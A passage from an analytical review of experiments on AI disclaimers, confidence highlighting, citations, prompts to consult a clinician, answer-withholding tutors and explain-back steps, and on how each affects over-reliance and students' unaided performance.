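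Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a permanent one, as they do with repeated false alarms. They suggest showing warnings only when errors are especially likely, which would make the disclaimer more like the doctors' traffic light.

In its favour, the disclaimer added almost no time. Relative to the time they had spent on their first answers, people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as the control group did. With implicit answers, this relative time nearly doubled on the bean questions. The disclaimer also had a useful effect on confidence in the LSAT task. Participants generally became more confident after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. But among people who followed the AI, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was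 right.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The LSAT results don't fit this interpretation well, because the disclaimer seems to have changed which advice people followed. The review also concludes that added friction can reduce reliance without making people more selective. The implicit answers on the bean questions are a good example.

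*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that a disclaimer could also backfire, because people may take an admission of possible mistakes as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. Bo and colleagues found little sign of this. People who saw their disclaimer rated the advice as less helpful than the control group did, and they didn't follow unhelpful advice more often. But their disclaimer asked people to verify the answer, and one that only admits that the AI can make mistakes might work differently.

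### Why some cues fail to separate right from wrong

Unlike a disclaimer, highlighting varies with the answer, but it didn't significantly improve the ratio in either task. An LLM produces text in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and assigns each a probability. The researchers marked pieces in red if the probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. The likely problem is that these probabilities don't reliably show whether a claim is true. A piece can have a low probability because another phrase would have meant the same thing, and a false claim can consist entirely of high-probability pieces. Participants also didn't know how the researchers had chosen the words. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, and said that it gave them less confidence.

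Wording can influence people in a similar way. *Is That Clear?* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that people can rely less on an LLM's answers when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, for example with "I'm not sure, but". This should make people more selective only if the model sounds unsure mainly when it is wrong, because a phrase added to every answer is just another disclaimer.

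Citations are a cue that users can check for themselves. *Is That Clear?* also cites research in which sources helped people reject an LLM's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an LLM raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 answers. The doctors also rated whether each source the LLM cited supported its answer.

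| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the LLM's right answer after starting with a wrong one | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own right answer when the LLM was wrong | 92% | 35% |

When doctors thought a source supported an answer, they were much more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers didn't randomly assign them, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the pattern could explain why research on citations seems contradictory. Wrong answers put people off when they have no good source, but are especially persuasive when a source appears to support them. Citations should therefore help most when the LLM rarely finds such a source for its mistakes.

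### Prompts to consult a person

A prompt to consult a clinician, teacher or colleague is the second form of human anchor. It could help where the other cues can't, because the person consulted may know something that both the user and the AI have missed. For example, a health assistant might end its answer by advising the patient to see a doctor if the pain returns.

The trials by Qazi, Bo and Tao and their colleagues don't show whether such a line works, because none of them gave it to some users and withheld it from others. Tao's trial of the PreA chatbot comes closest to the right setting, since patients used the chatbot themselves. But those patients were already due to see a specialist regardless of its advice, so the trial can't show whether a prompt would send the right people to a doctor.

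A prompt can help only if the patient notices it, believes that it applies to her and can reach someone. That person then has to recognise the AI's mistake, and the patient has to accept the correction. A prompt that many people read can therefore still prevent few errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people use a health assistant and 50 of them receive wrong advice. Without a prompt, 20% contact a clinician, and with one, 30% do. If clinicians correct 80% of the wrong advice they are asked about, the prompt leads to 100 more consultations and four more corrected errors, or 25 consultations for each correction.

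Showing the prompt more selectively would reduce the number of extra consultations for each correction. If it appeared to only 240 of the 1,000 users, including 40 of the 50 with wrong advice, it would lead to 24 extra consultations and about three corrections, or between seven and eight consultations per correction. Whether either version is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the errors are, how scarce appointments are, and whether people with correct advice benefit from seeing a clinician, for example through reassurance or a test they needed anyway.

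The clinician may also be a weaker check than the patient expects. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. An explanation from an LLM had a particularly strong effect when it came first. If an app wrongly diagnoses indigestion and the patient opens the appointment by saying so, she may therefore pass the mistake on to her doctor. A prompt to see a doctor could reduce this risk by suggesting that she describe her symptoms before mentioning the AI's answer.

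Schools and offices would need to judge the prompt by different results. A pupil who asks her teacher may be given the answer, which improves her homework but may teach her little, so a school should also test pupils without help. An employee who asks a colleague takes up two people's time, and the colleague may know no more than she does. The interface can also affect how often people consult each other. For example, answering first made the veterinary radiologists less likely to ask for a second opinion.

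### A trial of the prompt alone

A trial could isolate the effect of the prompt by giving everyone the same health assistant and randomly choosing who sees the prompt. Many assistants already suggest seeing a doctor, so the researchers would have to remove those suggestions from the control group's answers. Removing emergency warnings would be unethical, so both groups should keep them, and the trial should test only prompts about less urgent problems.

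Trials should also test the prompt separately from practical help. If one group sees a prompt with a booking button and the other sees neither, any increase in appointments could come from the button. Using four groups would solve this, with one seeing only the prompt, one only the button, one both and one neither.

The researchers should use appointment records to check whether people saw someone, because people may say that they followed a recommendation when they didn't. Independent clinicians who don't know which group each patient was in would then use the conversation and later medical records to decide whether the AI's advice was wrong and what care the patient needed. The main result would be the share of patients who received the right level of care, because a count of appointments alone would make the prompt look successful even if it sent only healthy people to the doctor.

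The trial would have to be large, because researchers can't plant dangerous errors in advice to real patients. A comparison of two groups would need about 290 people with wrong advice in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in consultations from 20% to 30% among them. If the assistant gives wrong advice to 5% of its users, each group would need about 5,800 users. Vignettes would be cheaper, but it is much easier for participants to say they would call a doctor than for patients to find one with a free appointment.

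## Do tutors that withhold answers protect what students can do alone?

Tutors that withhold answers seem to prevent most of the harm that an ordinary chatbot can do to students' unaided performance. There is much less evidence that students learn more with them than by practising without AI. In the two largest trials, students did better in some ways while using the tutor, but they did little or no better on a later test without it.

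### Why the unaided test matters most in education

A correct diagnosis helps the patient even if it came entirely from an AI. But a teacher already knows the answer to a homework problem, so a pupil's correct answer is useful only if the pupil learned something by working it out, or if it shows the teacher what the pupil can do. An answer copied from a chatbot serves neither purpose, even if the chatbot is always right.

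What pupils can do without AI can matter even if they will always have it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, argue that fractions may seem safe to leave to a calculator, but pupils who don't understand them can't go on to algebra. People also need some skill of their own to notice when an AI is wrong. The case for relying on AI is stronger for skills that little else depends on, such as formatting a bibliography.

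### How attempt-first and hints-only tutors work

An attempt-first tutor gives no help until the student has tried the problem, which is the own-answer-first step applied to teaching. A hints-only tutor can help at any point but never gives the final answer. These restricted versions are often called guarded tutors, and many combine both restrictions.

Suppose a pupil has to subtract 1/3 from 5/6. If she types "answer?" into an ordinary chatbot, it replies "1/2" and she moves on. An attempt-first tutor asks her to try first, and she enters 4/3, having subtracted the top and bottom numbers separately. A hints-only tutor could then point out that 4/3 is more than she started with, and ask whether she should rewrite 1/3 in sixths or subtract the bottom numbers. She chooses sixths. The tutor confirms that the pieces have to be the same size and tells her to carry on. Although she has had a lot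 of help, she does the calculation herself, writing 5/6 − 2/6 = 3/6 and simplifying it to 1/2.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested a tutor with a similar hint. When a student clicks "Help me get started", the tutor offers two possible first steps, one correct and the other based on a common misunderstanding. The button then disappears until she has attempted two more questions.

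Hints don't guarantee that students think. A student who guesses between two options will be right half the time, and a long enough series of hints can amount to a full solution. A tutor can also withhold too much, as LearnLM did when it kept questioning pupils who had already found the answer.

### Ordinary and guarded GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known trial, which compared an ordinary chatbot, a tutor with guardrails and no AI. The trial included nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. Its four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

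In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, which was loaded with the current problem and instructed to act as a tutor. A third group had a guarded version with the same chat window, but its instructions also included correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an order to give hints without revealing the answer.

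| | Practice score, with any help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Scores are out of 100, and the AI groups' scores are adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its students did about as well on the exam as students who had no AI.

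The guardrails therefore removed nearly all of the measured harm, but the results don't show that they improved learning. The guarded group scored 0.4 points lower on the exam than the group without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. If the school had looked only at practice scores, it would have thought that the tutor more than doubled what students could do.

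The benefit of the guarded tutor depends on what students would otherwise use. Students who switched to it from an ordinary chatbot would gain about five points on an exam like this, while those who switched from a textbook would gain nothing measurable. The comparison also assumes that students stay with the guarded tutor. In this trial, a teacher and another staff member in the room made sure that nobody opened other websites, but a student at home can easily switch to an ordinary chatbot.

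Students were poor judges of the effects. According to Bastani and colleagues, those who had used ordinary GPT-4 didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Those who had used the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they hadn't. A school therefore can't choose between tutors by asking students which one taught them more.

### Misleading answers or missed practice

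Ordinary GPT-4 could have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods or by giving them answers that they copied instead of practising. A more accurate model would solve the problem of wrong methods but could make copying more tempting.

To separate these explanations, Bastani and colleagues sent the ordinary chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time. They then checked whether exam scores had fallen most on problems that matched the ones the chatbot got wrong.

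During practice, the chatbot's errors clearly lowered students' scores. On the exam, the harm was only 2.9 points greater for problems where the chatbot's reasoning was always wrong than for those where it was always right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arithmetic errors may have done more harm, but that estimate is also uncertain. The researchers conclude that students mainly used GPT-4 as a "crutch". Their evidence favours that explanation but doesn't rule out some harm from the errors.

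Practice scores in the trial counted towards students' final grades, which gave students a reason to take practice seriously but may also have encouraged them to copy answers from the chatbot. The harm might be smaller in a class where practice is ungraded, or larger in one where students see no reason to do it.

### Giving up sooner after a few minutes of help

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that even correct answers can harm unaided performance. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the right answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The reading experiment used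 five questions with AI and then three without. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In every experiment, people who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems. Skipped problems account for about half of each gap, and wrong answers for the rest. In the reading experiment, the 13-point gap consists of seven points from extra skipping and six from extra wrong answers. The difference in skipping could be due to chance in the second fraction experiment, but not in the other two.

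The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with an AI that had the answers could easily solve that many. They excluded 26% of the group without AI for this or for failing an attention check, but only 3% of the group with AI. So the remaining people without AI were probably better at fractions to begin with than those with AI. The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone received help, and its six-point gap is a better estimate.

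Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence, since participants knew they wouldn't be penalized for wrong answers. But they weren't rewarded for right answers either, so skipping was a sensible way to finish early. Students with an exam to pass might persist longer. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI. To allow for this, the second experiment gave the other group a sidebar of solved examples and removed it at the same point. But that group had already seen these solutions, so losing them was probably much less frustrating than losing GPT-5.

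The researchers offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. After the AI has solved problems in seconds, working alone may seem slower and harder than before. People who rarely solve anything alone also have less chance to find out that they can. No one has tested either explanation directly. The final problems came immediately after people lost access to the AI, so the effect might be gone by the next day or might build up with daily use.

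### Did people who asked for hints do better?

In the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. Of the group with access, 61% had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it.

| Use of the AI | Solved on the final three problems | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
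| Not used | 89% | 7% |
| No access | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who had no access to AI, but this is weaker evidence for hints-only tutors than it seems, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who didn't use it practised under almost the same conditions as the group without access, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. Most likely, people who passed up readily available answers were unusually able or determined. People who asked for hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers. All these groups had similar scores on a test before the AI became available, but that test had only three easy problems and couldn't have measured determination very well.

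Liu and colleagues didn't test a hints-only version, which would have to be assigned at random to show whether hints protect people. They consider it worth testing but expect such tutors to help only "at the margins" as long as an assistant that gives complete answers is always available.

### Training students to ask for reasoning

A university can teach students how to use a chatbot instead of restricting it. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, tried this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. They divided 50 students into three groups with similar first-week scores. One group practised without an LLM, another could use one freely, and the third used the same LLM after being taught how. Students took all quizzes and the final exam, which came two weeks after the last quiz, without help.

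The training presented the LLM as a tutor that could be wrong. It gave students six rules: ask for reasoning before answers, ask about concepts, take hints one step at a time, practise actively, check the LLM's responses, and use the LLM honestly. The software did not enforce these rules, but all students had to submit handwritten work, so even those who obtained a full solution had to write it out.

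Training partly changed how students used the LLM. In their transcripts, students assigned to the training followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules, compared with 2.4 for those with free access. The researchers then regrouped four students by their actual behavior. In the resulting trained-use group, students asked for reasoning before answers in every transcript, but asked for step-by-step hints in only 41% and practiced actively in only 26%.

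The effect on unaided performance is unclear. Students in the regrouped training group tended to do better on the quizzes, but they had no consistent advantage in practice. Amanlou and colleagues call the quiz results "promising" and don't claim that the training caused them. This caution is justified, because students who ask for reasoning without being told to may already be better students. The researchers regrouped people before looking at their later scores, so they couldn't choose the groups that gave the best result, but this doesn't remove any such difference between students.

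Each group also had only about 12 students, as just 37 completed enough of the course to be included. Replacing two students in a group of 12 with two who each scored 30 points higher would raise the group's average by five points, about as much as the harm from ordinary GPT-4 in the Turkish trial. The course is therefore better evidence that students can learn to ask different questions than it is that asking them improves exam results.

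### Hints combined with a mastery rule

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested whether a guarded tutor works better when students can't move on without understanding the material. Their trial ran in March and April 2026 in 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In it, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14) used a mathematics website called NUMI for one class period. About a week later, 6,327 of them took a short test without help.

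All pupils had videos, practice questions, feedback and worked solutions. Half were also randomly assigned an AI tutor, which gave hints for the first step and led them through the solution after a mistake. Within each group, half the pupils had a mastery rule: they had to get three answers right in a row before moving on to the next part. Each pupil practised one of two topics but was tested on both, so the researchers could compare results on practised and unpractised material.

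The mastery rule made pupils practise more. Without AI, it raised the average number of questions completed in the first exercise from 5.2 to 9.8, and the share of pupils who got three in a row right from 30% to 58%. But a week later, these pupils did no better than those without the rule. Some may have reached three in a row by guessing or by repeating a method they soon forgot.

By contrast, the AI tutor cut the number of questions pupils completed in the first exercise under the mastery rule from 9.8 to about 6.9, although they spent slightly more time on them. They also recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts.

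| After a mistake, with the mastery rule | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Next attempt was right | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| Average attempts until a right answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Average minutes until a right answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |

These pupils were still using the tutor, so the table shows better assisted practice, not necessarily better learning. The comparison also includes only pupils who made mistakes, and the tutor affected who made them. If its first-step hints prevented easy mistakes, the remaining mistakes would have been harder to recover from, which would hide some of the tutor's benefit. Other differences between the pupils who made mistakes could have made the benefit look larger than it was.

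### What remained a week later

The test a week later is more direct evidence, though it had only four questions. The table shows the results for pupils with the mastery rule.

| Right answers a week later | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First exercise, practised topic | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| First exercise, other topic | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| Second exercise, practised topic | 37.0% | 38.2% |
| Second exercise, other topic | 30.3% | 32.0% |

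The most encouraging result is the gain of about three points on the first exercise in the practised topic. Almost every pupil reached that exercise, and there was no similar gain in the topic they hadn't practised. But if the tutor had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time. When the researchers combined both exercises and subtracted the scores for the unpractised topic, the advantage from AI was only 0.026 of a question out of two, which could easily be chance.

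There is also some evidence that the tutor works better with the mastery rule. Among pupils who had the rule, those with AI scored about two points higher on the practised topic than those without AI, while among pupils who didn't have the rule, those with AI scored about two points lower. About half of the apparent benefit of combining AI with the rule therefore comes from pupils with AI doing slightly worse when they didn't have the rule. Neither difference is clear by itself. The contrast between them is statistically significant, but it was weaker when the researchers took scores on the other topic into account.

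Oreopoulos and colleagues also found a larger gain, of 5.9 points, on the topics they classed as more difficult, and no gain on the easier ones. They had expected a tutor to help most when pupils are stuck. But pupils without AI did better on the delayed questions from the "more difficult" topics (44%) than on those from the easier ones (30%), so difficulty may not explain the pattern.

Although thousands of pupils took part, the trial was too small to detect a three-point gain reliably. An 80% chance of detecting one on a single question would require more than 7,000 pupils under the mastery rule, over twice as many as took the test. Lengthening the test would be cheaper than recruiting more pupils. A single class period is also very little tuition. Among pupils with neither AI nor the rule, practising a topic raised scores by only about five points per question, so a three-point gain from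 adding the tutor would be large by comparison, if it were real.

This result is slightly more positive than that of the Turkish trial, even though the comparison group in Tennessee had more help. Those pupils had videos, immediate feedback and worked solutions, while the Turkish students without AI had only books and notes. Pupils with the tutor in Tennessee completed about 30% fewer questions in the first exercise but still did at least as well on it a week later. They may have learned more from each question, but they had less time for the rest of the lesson.

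### Which part of a guarded tutor does the work?

Guarded tutors usually combine several features, and most trials test them together. In the Turkish trial, the guarded version withheld answers, but it also had correct solutions and teachers' notes, while the ordinary version was wrong about half the time. Students who used the guarded version may have done better on the exam because they couldn't copy from it, because it was more accurate, or because the teachers knew which mistakes to expect.

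Withholding answers is the most plausible explanation for the reduced harm. The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues show that people can do worse after using an AI that has the correct solutions, so accuracy alone probably wouldn't have protected the Turkish students. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggested replies to human tutors. Tutors who had it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were more likely to master a topic. But better suggestions could also have helped those students in other ways. A direct test would give two groups the same model and the same solutions, but let the model reveal answers to only one group.

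The case for required attempts is weaker, because none of these trials randomly varied whether students had to try a problem before getting help. The Tennessee trial provides only indirect evidence. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement after mistakes came from the hint button, which pupils could use before making an attempt. The button accounted for most of the small advantage between the first and second questions. Between the second and third, excluding the button's estimated effect reduced the advantage from 9.4 points to 5.9, so the help that followed a wrong answer seems to have contributed too. These estimates depend on assumptions about what pupils would have done without the button.

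Teachers may not need to write the hints themselves. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared ChatGPT's hints with human tutors' hints in an experiment with 274 participants. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those without help. ChatGPT's hints also did better than the tutors' hints, but that difference could be due to chance. A person had checked ChatGPT's hints before participants saw them, so teachers may still be needed to catch errors, or to supply solutions and notes on common mistakes, even if the wording of each hint matters little.

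The mastery rule has had the clearest test because the Tennessee trial assigned it separately from the AI. On its own, the rule led students to practise more but did not measurably improve their later performance. It may still make a tutor more useful by giving students a reason to understand their mistakes, but the evidence for this is an uncertain comparison between students with and without the rule.

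How a tutor chooses practice problems may also affect what students can do alone. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, Bastani describes in an interview a programming course in which two groups of students got practice problems in different orders. One group went from easy to hard in a fixed order. For the other, software used each student's chatbot conversations and attempted solutions to decide whether the next problem should be harder. The students with the personalised order did better on the final exam. Since the rest of the course was the same, this gain came from choosing suitable problems, not from giving students less help.

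## Does having to explain or question the AI's output help?

Questioning an AI's output may help people find its mistakes, but in the main experiment on this, even the most effective question was not clearly better than no question. Researchers have mostly tested explain-back as a way to help people learn, and it may do that. But the trials included no wrong AI answers, so they can't show whether explain-back reduces over-reliance.

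### How an explain-back step works

An explain-back step lets the AI give its full answer before the user explains it, unlike a hints-only tutor. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested one version, called "future-self explanations", in Deep3, a chat assistant for students.

Suppose a student asks why a bond's price falls when interest rates rise. Deep3's LLM replies that the bond pays a fixed amount, so people who can earn more from new bonds will buy the old one only at a discount. It then adds, "Explain what you understood from my response". The student writes that the bond now pays less, which is wrong because its payments haven't changed. The LLM corrects her, explains the point again and repeats the request. This time she writes that the old bond pays the same as before but new ones pay more. The LLM confirms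 that she has understood and stops asking.

The same LLM writes the answer and judges the student's version of it. This step can catch a student's misreading of the answer, but it is poorly suited to catching errors in the answer itself.

| | Her version matches the AI's | Her version differs from the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | The LLM confirms that she understood | The LLM corrects her misunderstanding |
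| The AI is wrong | The LLM confirms its own mistake | The LLM may "correct" her even if she is right |

If the student writes the right explanation and then abandons it because of the LLM's reply, the step has increased over-reliance. Her explanation might instead lead the LLM to correct its mistake. Eleftheriou and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiment can't show which would happen more often.

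Challenging an answer is a different task from explaining it. A doctor can accurately restate a system's reasons for diagnosing a heart attack without considering whether the diagnosis is right. Asking her which findings the diagnosis fails to explain gives her a reason to look again at a finding such as unequal blood pressures. Asking her why she accepts the diagnosis falls between the two, because she can answer by repeating the system's reasons or by checking them.

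Some evidence suggests that questions from the AI help. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when the AI phrased its explanations as questions.

### What Deep3's users learned

Eleftheriou and colleagues randomly assigned 85 people aged 19 to 27, most of them university students, to a standard assistant or to one of three Deep3 modes. One mode used explain-back. The contrastive mode answered the user, then added counterarguments and follow-up questions. The guided-hints mode withheld the solution unless the user pressed a button to see it.

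Participants spent up to 8 minutes learning about an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered an open question, and a researcher graded their answers.

People got the lowest grades with the standard assistant, averaging 1.90 out of 3 for the concept and 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle. The table shows how much better they did with each Deep3 mode, measured in Cohen's d, which is almost the same as Hedges' g. The p-values are corrected for making three comparisons.

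| Compared with the standard assistant | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-back | 0.74 (p = 0.073) | 0.70 (p = 0.097) |
| Contrastive | 0.32 (p = 0.970) | 0.74 (p = 0.080) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 (p = 0.254) | 1.14 (p = 0.002) |

Only the gain from guided hints on the puzzle is clearly more than chance. The explain-back effects would be fairly large if they were real, but with about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed effects of that size.

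Some of the improvement in every Deep3 mode, including explain-back, could also have come from features that all three modes shared. They all gave shorter answers than the standard assistant, which replied with everything at once, and they all had buttons for making summaries and quizzes.

### Confidence and workload

The most interesting claim for explain-back is that it made people's confidence more realistic. On the concept task, people with the standard assistant rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5. Those who explained back rated theirs at 4.32 and averaged a grade of 2.36 out of 3. The ratings and grades are easier to compare on a scale from 0 to 100.

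| Concept task, converted to 0–100 | Standard assistant | Explain-back |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating of understanding | 91 | 83 |
| Grade | 63 | 79 |
| Gap | 28 | 4 |

The gap shrank mainly because grades were higher, and the difference in grades could be due to chance. The conversion is also rough, since nobody knows whether a rating of 4 out of 5 should correspond to a particular grade. These are group averages, so they can't show whether individuals knew how well they had done. A group in which half the people were overconfident and half underconfident could have no gap.

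Less overconfidence would still be useful if it made people check more. A user who discovers that she can't explain an answer may look for another source before acting on it. The experiment didn't test this, because participants didn't have to decide whether to check an answer before acting on it.

The abstract also says that explain-back imposed a higher workload, but workload questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.647). The claim seems to rest partly on the finding that people in the explain-back group who sent more messages reported more frustration, but people who struggled with the concept would probably have done both.

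It is unclear whether explain-back users finished the concept task faster or slower than people with the standard assistant. According to the paper's text, they were significantly faster, which would be surprising for a step that adds writing. But the results table gives this difference the same positive sign as increases in messages and grades, which would mean they took longer.

### How much explaining the users did

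Participants using Deep3's explain-back mode wrote an average of between 1.00 and 1.11 explanations per task, which is less explaining than the mode's description suggests. The request to explain appeared as the last line of the AI's message, and some people took it for part of the answer. Two participants said they were unsure whether they had to reply. Eleftheriou and colleagues suggest that a dedicated button would make the request clearer.

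Users could also keep the AI's answer in view while they wrote. One participant described scrolling up to check it. This is a sensible way to check understanding, but it also lets users reword the answer without thinking it through. If the software hid the answer until they finished writing, they would have to reconstruct the argument from memory, which is harder and more likely to reveal gaps in their understanding.

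People skipped even more of the contrastive mode's challenges, answering about 0.8 of the roughly 2.5 sets of questions they received per task. Their average frustration was the lowest in the experiment, which Eleftheriou and colleagues attribute partly to the freedom to choose whether to answer. The researchers also note that this freedom lets users avoid the thinking that the questions were meant to prompt. People already inclined to accept the AI's answer are probably the least likely to answer an optional question about what is wrong with it.

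### Explaining calculus answers to an LLM

*Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding version, in which an LLM scored each explanation and asked for revisions. Learners explained their own correct answers, so the study tested self-explanation rather than explain-back of an AI's output.

The 92 participants were American adults who had taken fewer than three college mathematics courses. All practised calculus for 60 minutes, with hints, and had to keep trying each problem until they got it right. After each correct answer, one group went straight to the next problem, another chose the correct explanation from three options, and a third wrote an explanation, which the LLM marked red, yellow or green. The LLM showed the third group a model explanation after two unsuccessful attempts.

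One question was why a function can be continuous at a point (its graph has no break there) and still have no derivative (no single slope) there. In the paper's example, the learner's first attempt is "Because it is what it is", which the LLM marks red. Her next attempt mentions a sharp corner, and the LLM marks it yellow because she doesn't add that the slopes on the two sides differ.

| | No explanation | Chose an explanation | Wrote an explanation |
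|---|---|---|---|
| Problems completed in 60 minutes | 58.9 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| Score before practice | 75.2% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Score after practice | 84.6% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

Writing explanations raised the average time per problem from about one minute to three and a half. The group that wrote explanations completed fewer than a third as many problems as the group that didn't, but their scores improved by about the same amount. Explaining may have helped them learn more from each problem. Alternatively, the other group may have learned most of what it could from its first 20 or so problems and gained little from the next 40. Everyone started at about 75%, which left limited room for improvement.

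The same issue of time arises in earlier research on self-explanation. Chen and colleagues cite two experiments in which self-explanation lost its advantage when the comparison group spent the extra minutes on more practice. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite one of these experiments for nearly the opposite conclusion, that explaining led to better conceptual understanding than extra practice did. Equal time is the fairer comparison for a school because lessons have a fixed length.

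### Better explanations on unfamiliar problems

The test after practice also included transfer problems, which required learners to apply their knowledge in a new way. In some, learners had to say whether a function had a derivative at a point but weren't given the slope needed to decide, so the right answer was "Not enough information". On these, people who had practised writing explanations wrote better ones, by 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 22.6). They also chose the right answer 9.3 points more often, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.183).

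This was the only significant result among ten comparisons on transfer problems, and Chen and colleagues don't report correcting for the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, at least one result this strong would appear by chance fairly often. An LLM also graded the test explanations, using the same score range as the practice feedback. The writers had therefore spent an hour learning what scores well with this kind of grader, such as mentioning the slopes on both sides of a corner, which may explain some of their advantage.

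The LLM graded explanations reasonably well. Two people graded a sample, and the paper's first author resolved their disagreements. The LLM's agreement with the resulting grades was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to make checked explanations practical for a school, without the hundreds of handwritten rules that older tutoring software needed. The same level of agreement would be less reassuring if a wrong grade could stop a nurse from giving a drug.

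The trial can't show which part of the explanation step helped. Participants who wrote their own explanations also got feedback and sometimes saw a model explanation, while the group that didn't explain got neither. Choosing an explanation from a list had no clear effect on any measure, so recognising a good reason may not be enough.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Neither of these trials included mistakes by the AI, but Ghosh and colleagues planted some in their experiment on office work. They gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan in numbered steps and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant extra steps.

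Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was to use. One group then had to pick a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Another group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI, with a bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when someone accepted flawed work without noticing the error.

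The table lists the differences that remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Order of the groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Lowest with assumption questions, highest with what-if questions | Assumption vs what-if (p = 0.008) |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with assumption questions, highest with no question | None |
| Accuracy of feedback | Highest with assumption questions, then both, no question and what-if | Assumption vs what-if (p = 0.04) |
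| Changed their rating of the AI's work | Most often with assumption questions, least often with no question | Assumption vs no question (p = 0.03) and vs what-if (p = 0.03) |

People asked assumption questions therefore over-relied less than those asked what-if questions, but not significantly less than those asked nothing. The paper's conclusion that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than this result supports. Part of the gap between the two question groups arose because the what-if group over-relied more than the control group, although that difference could be due to chance.

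The test statistic gives a rough estimate of the gap in over-reliance between the two kinds of question. If participants missed the error in between a fifth and four-fifths of cases, the gap was about 15 to 20 percentage points, which would matter in an office. But the test treated each person's three answers as independent, which overstates the evidence.

### A problem in the adjusted results

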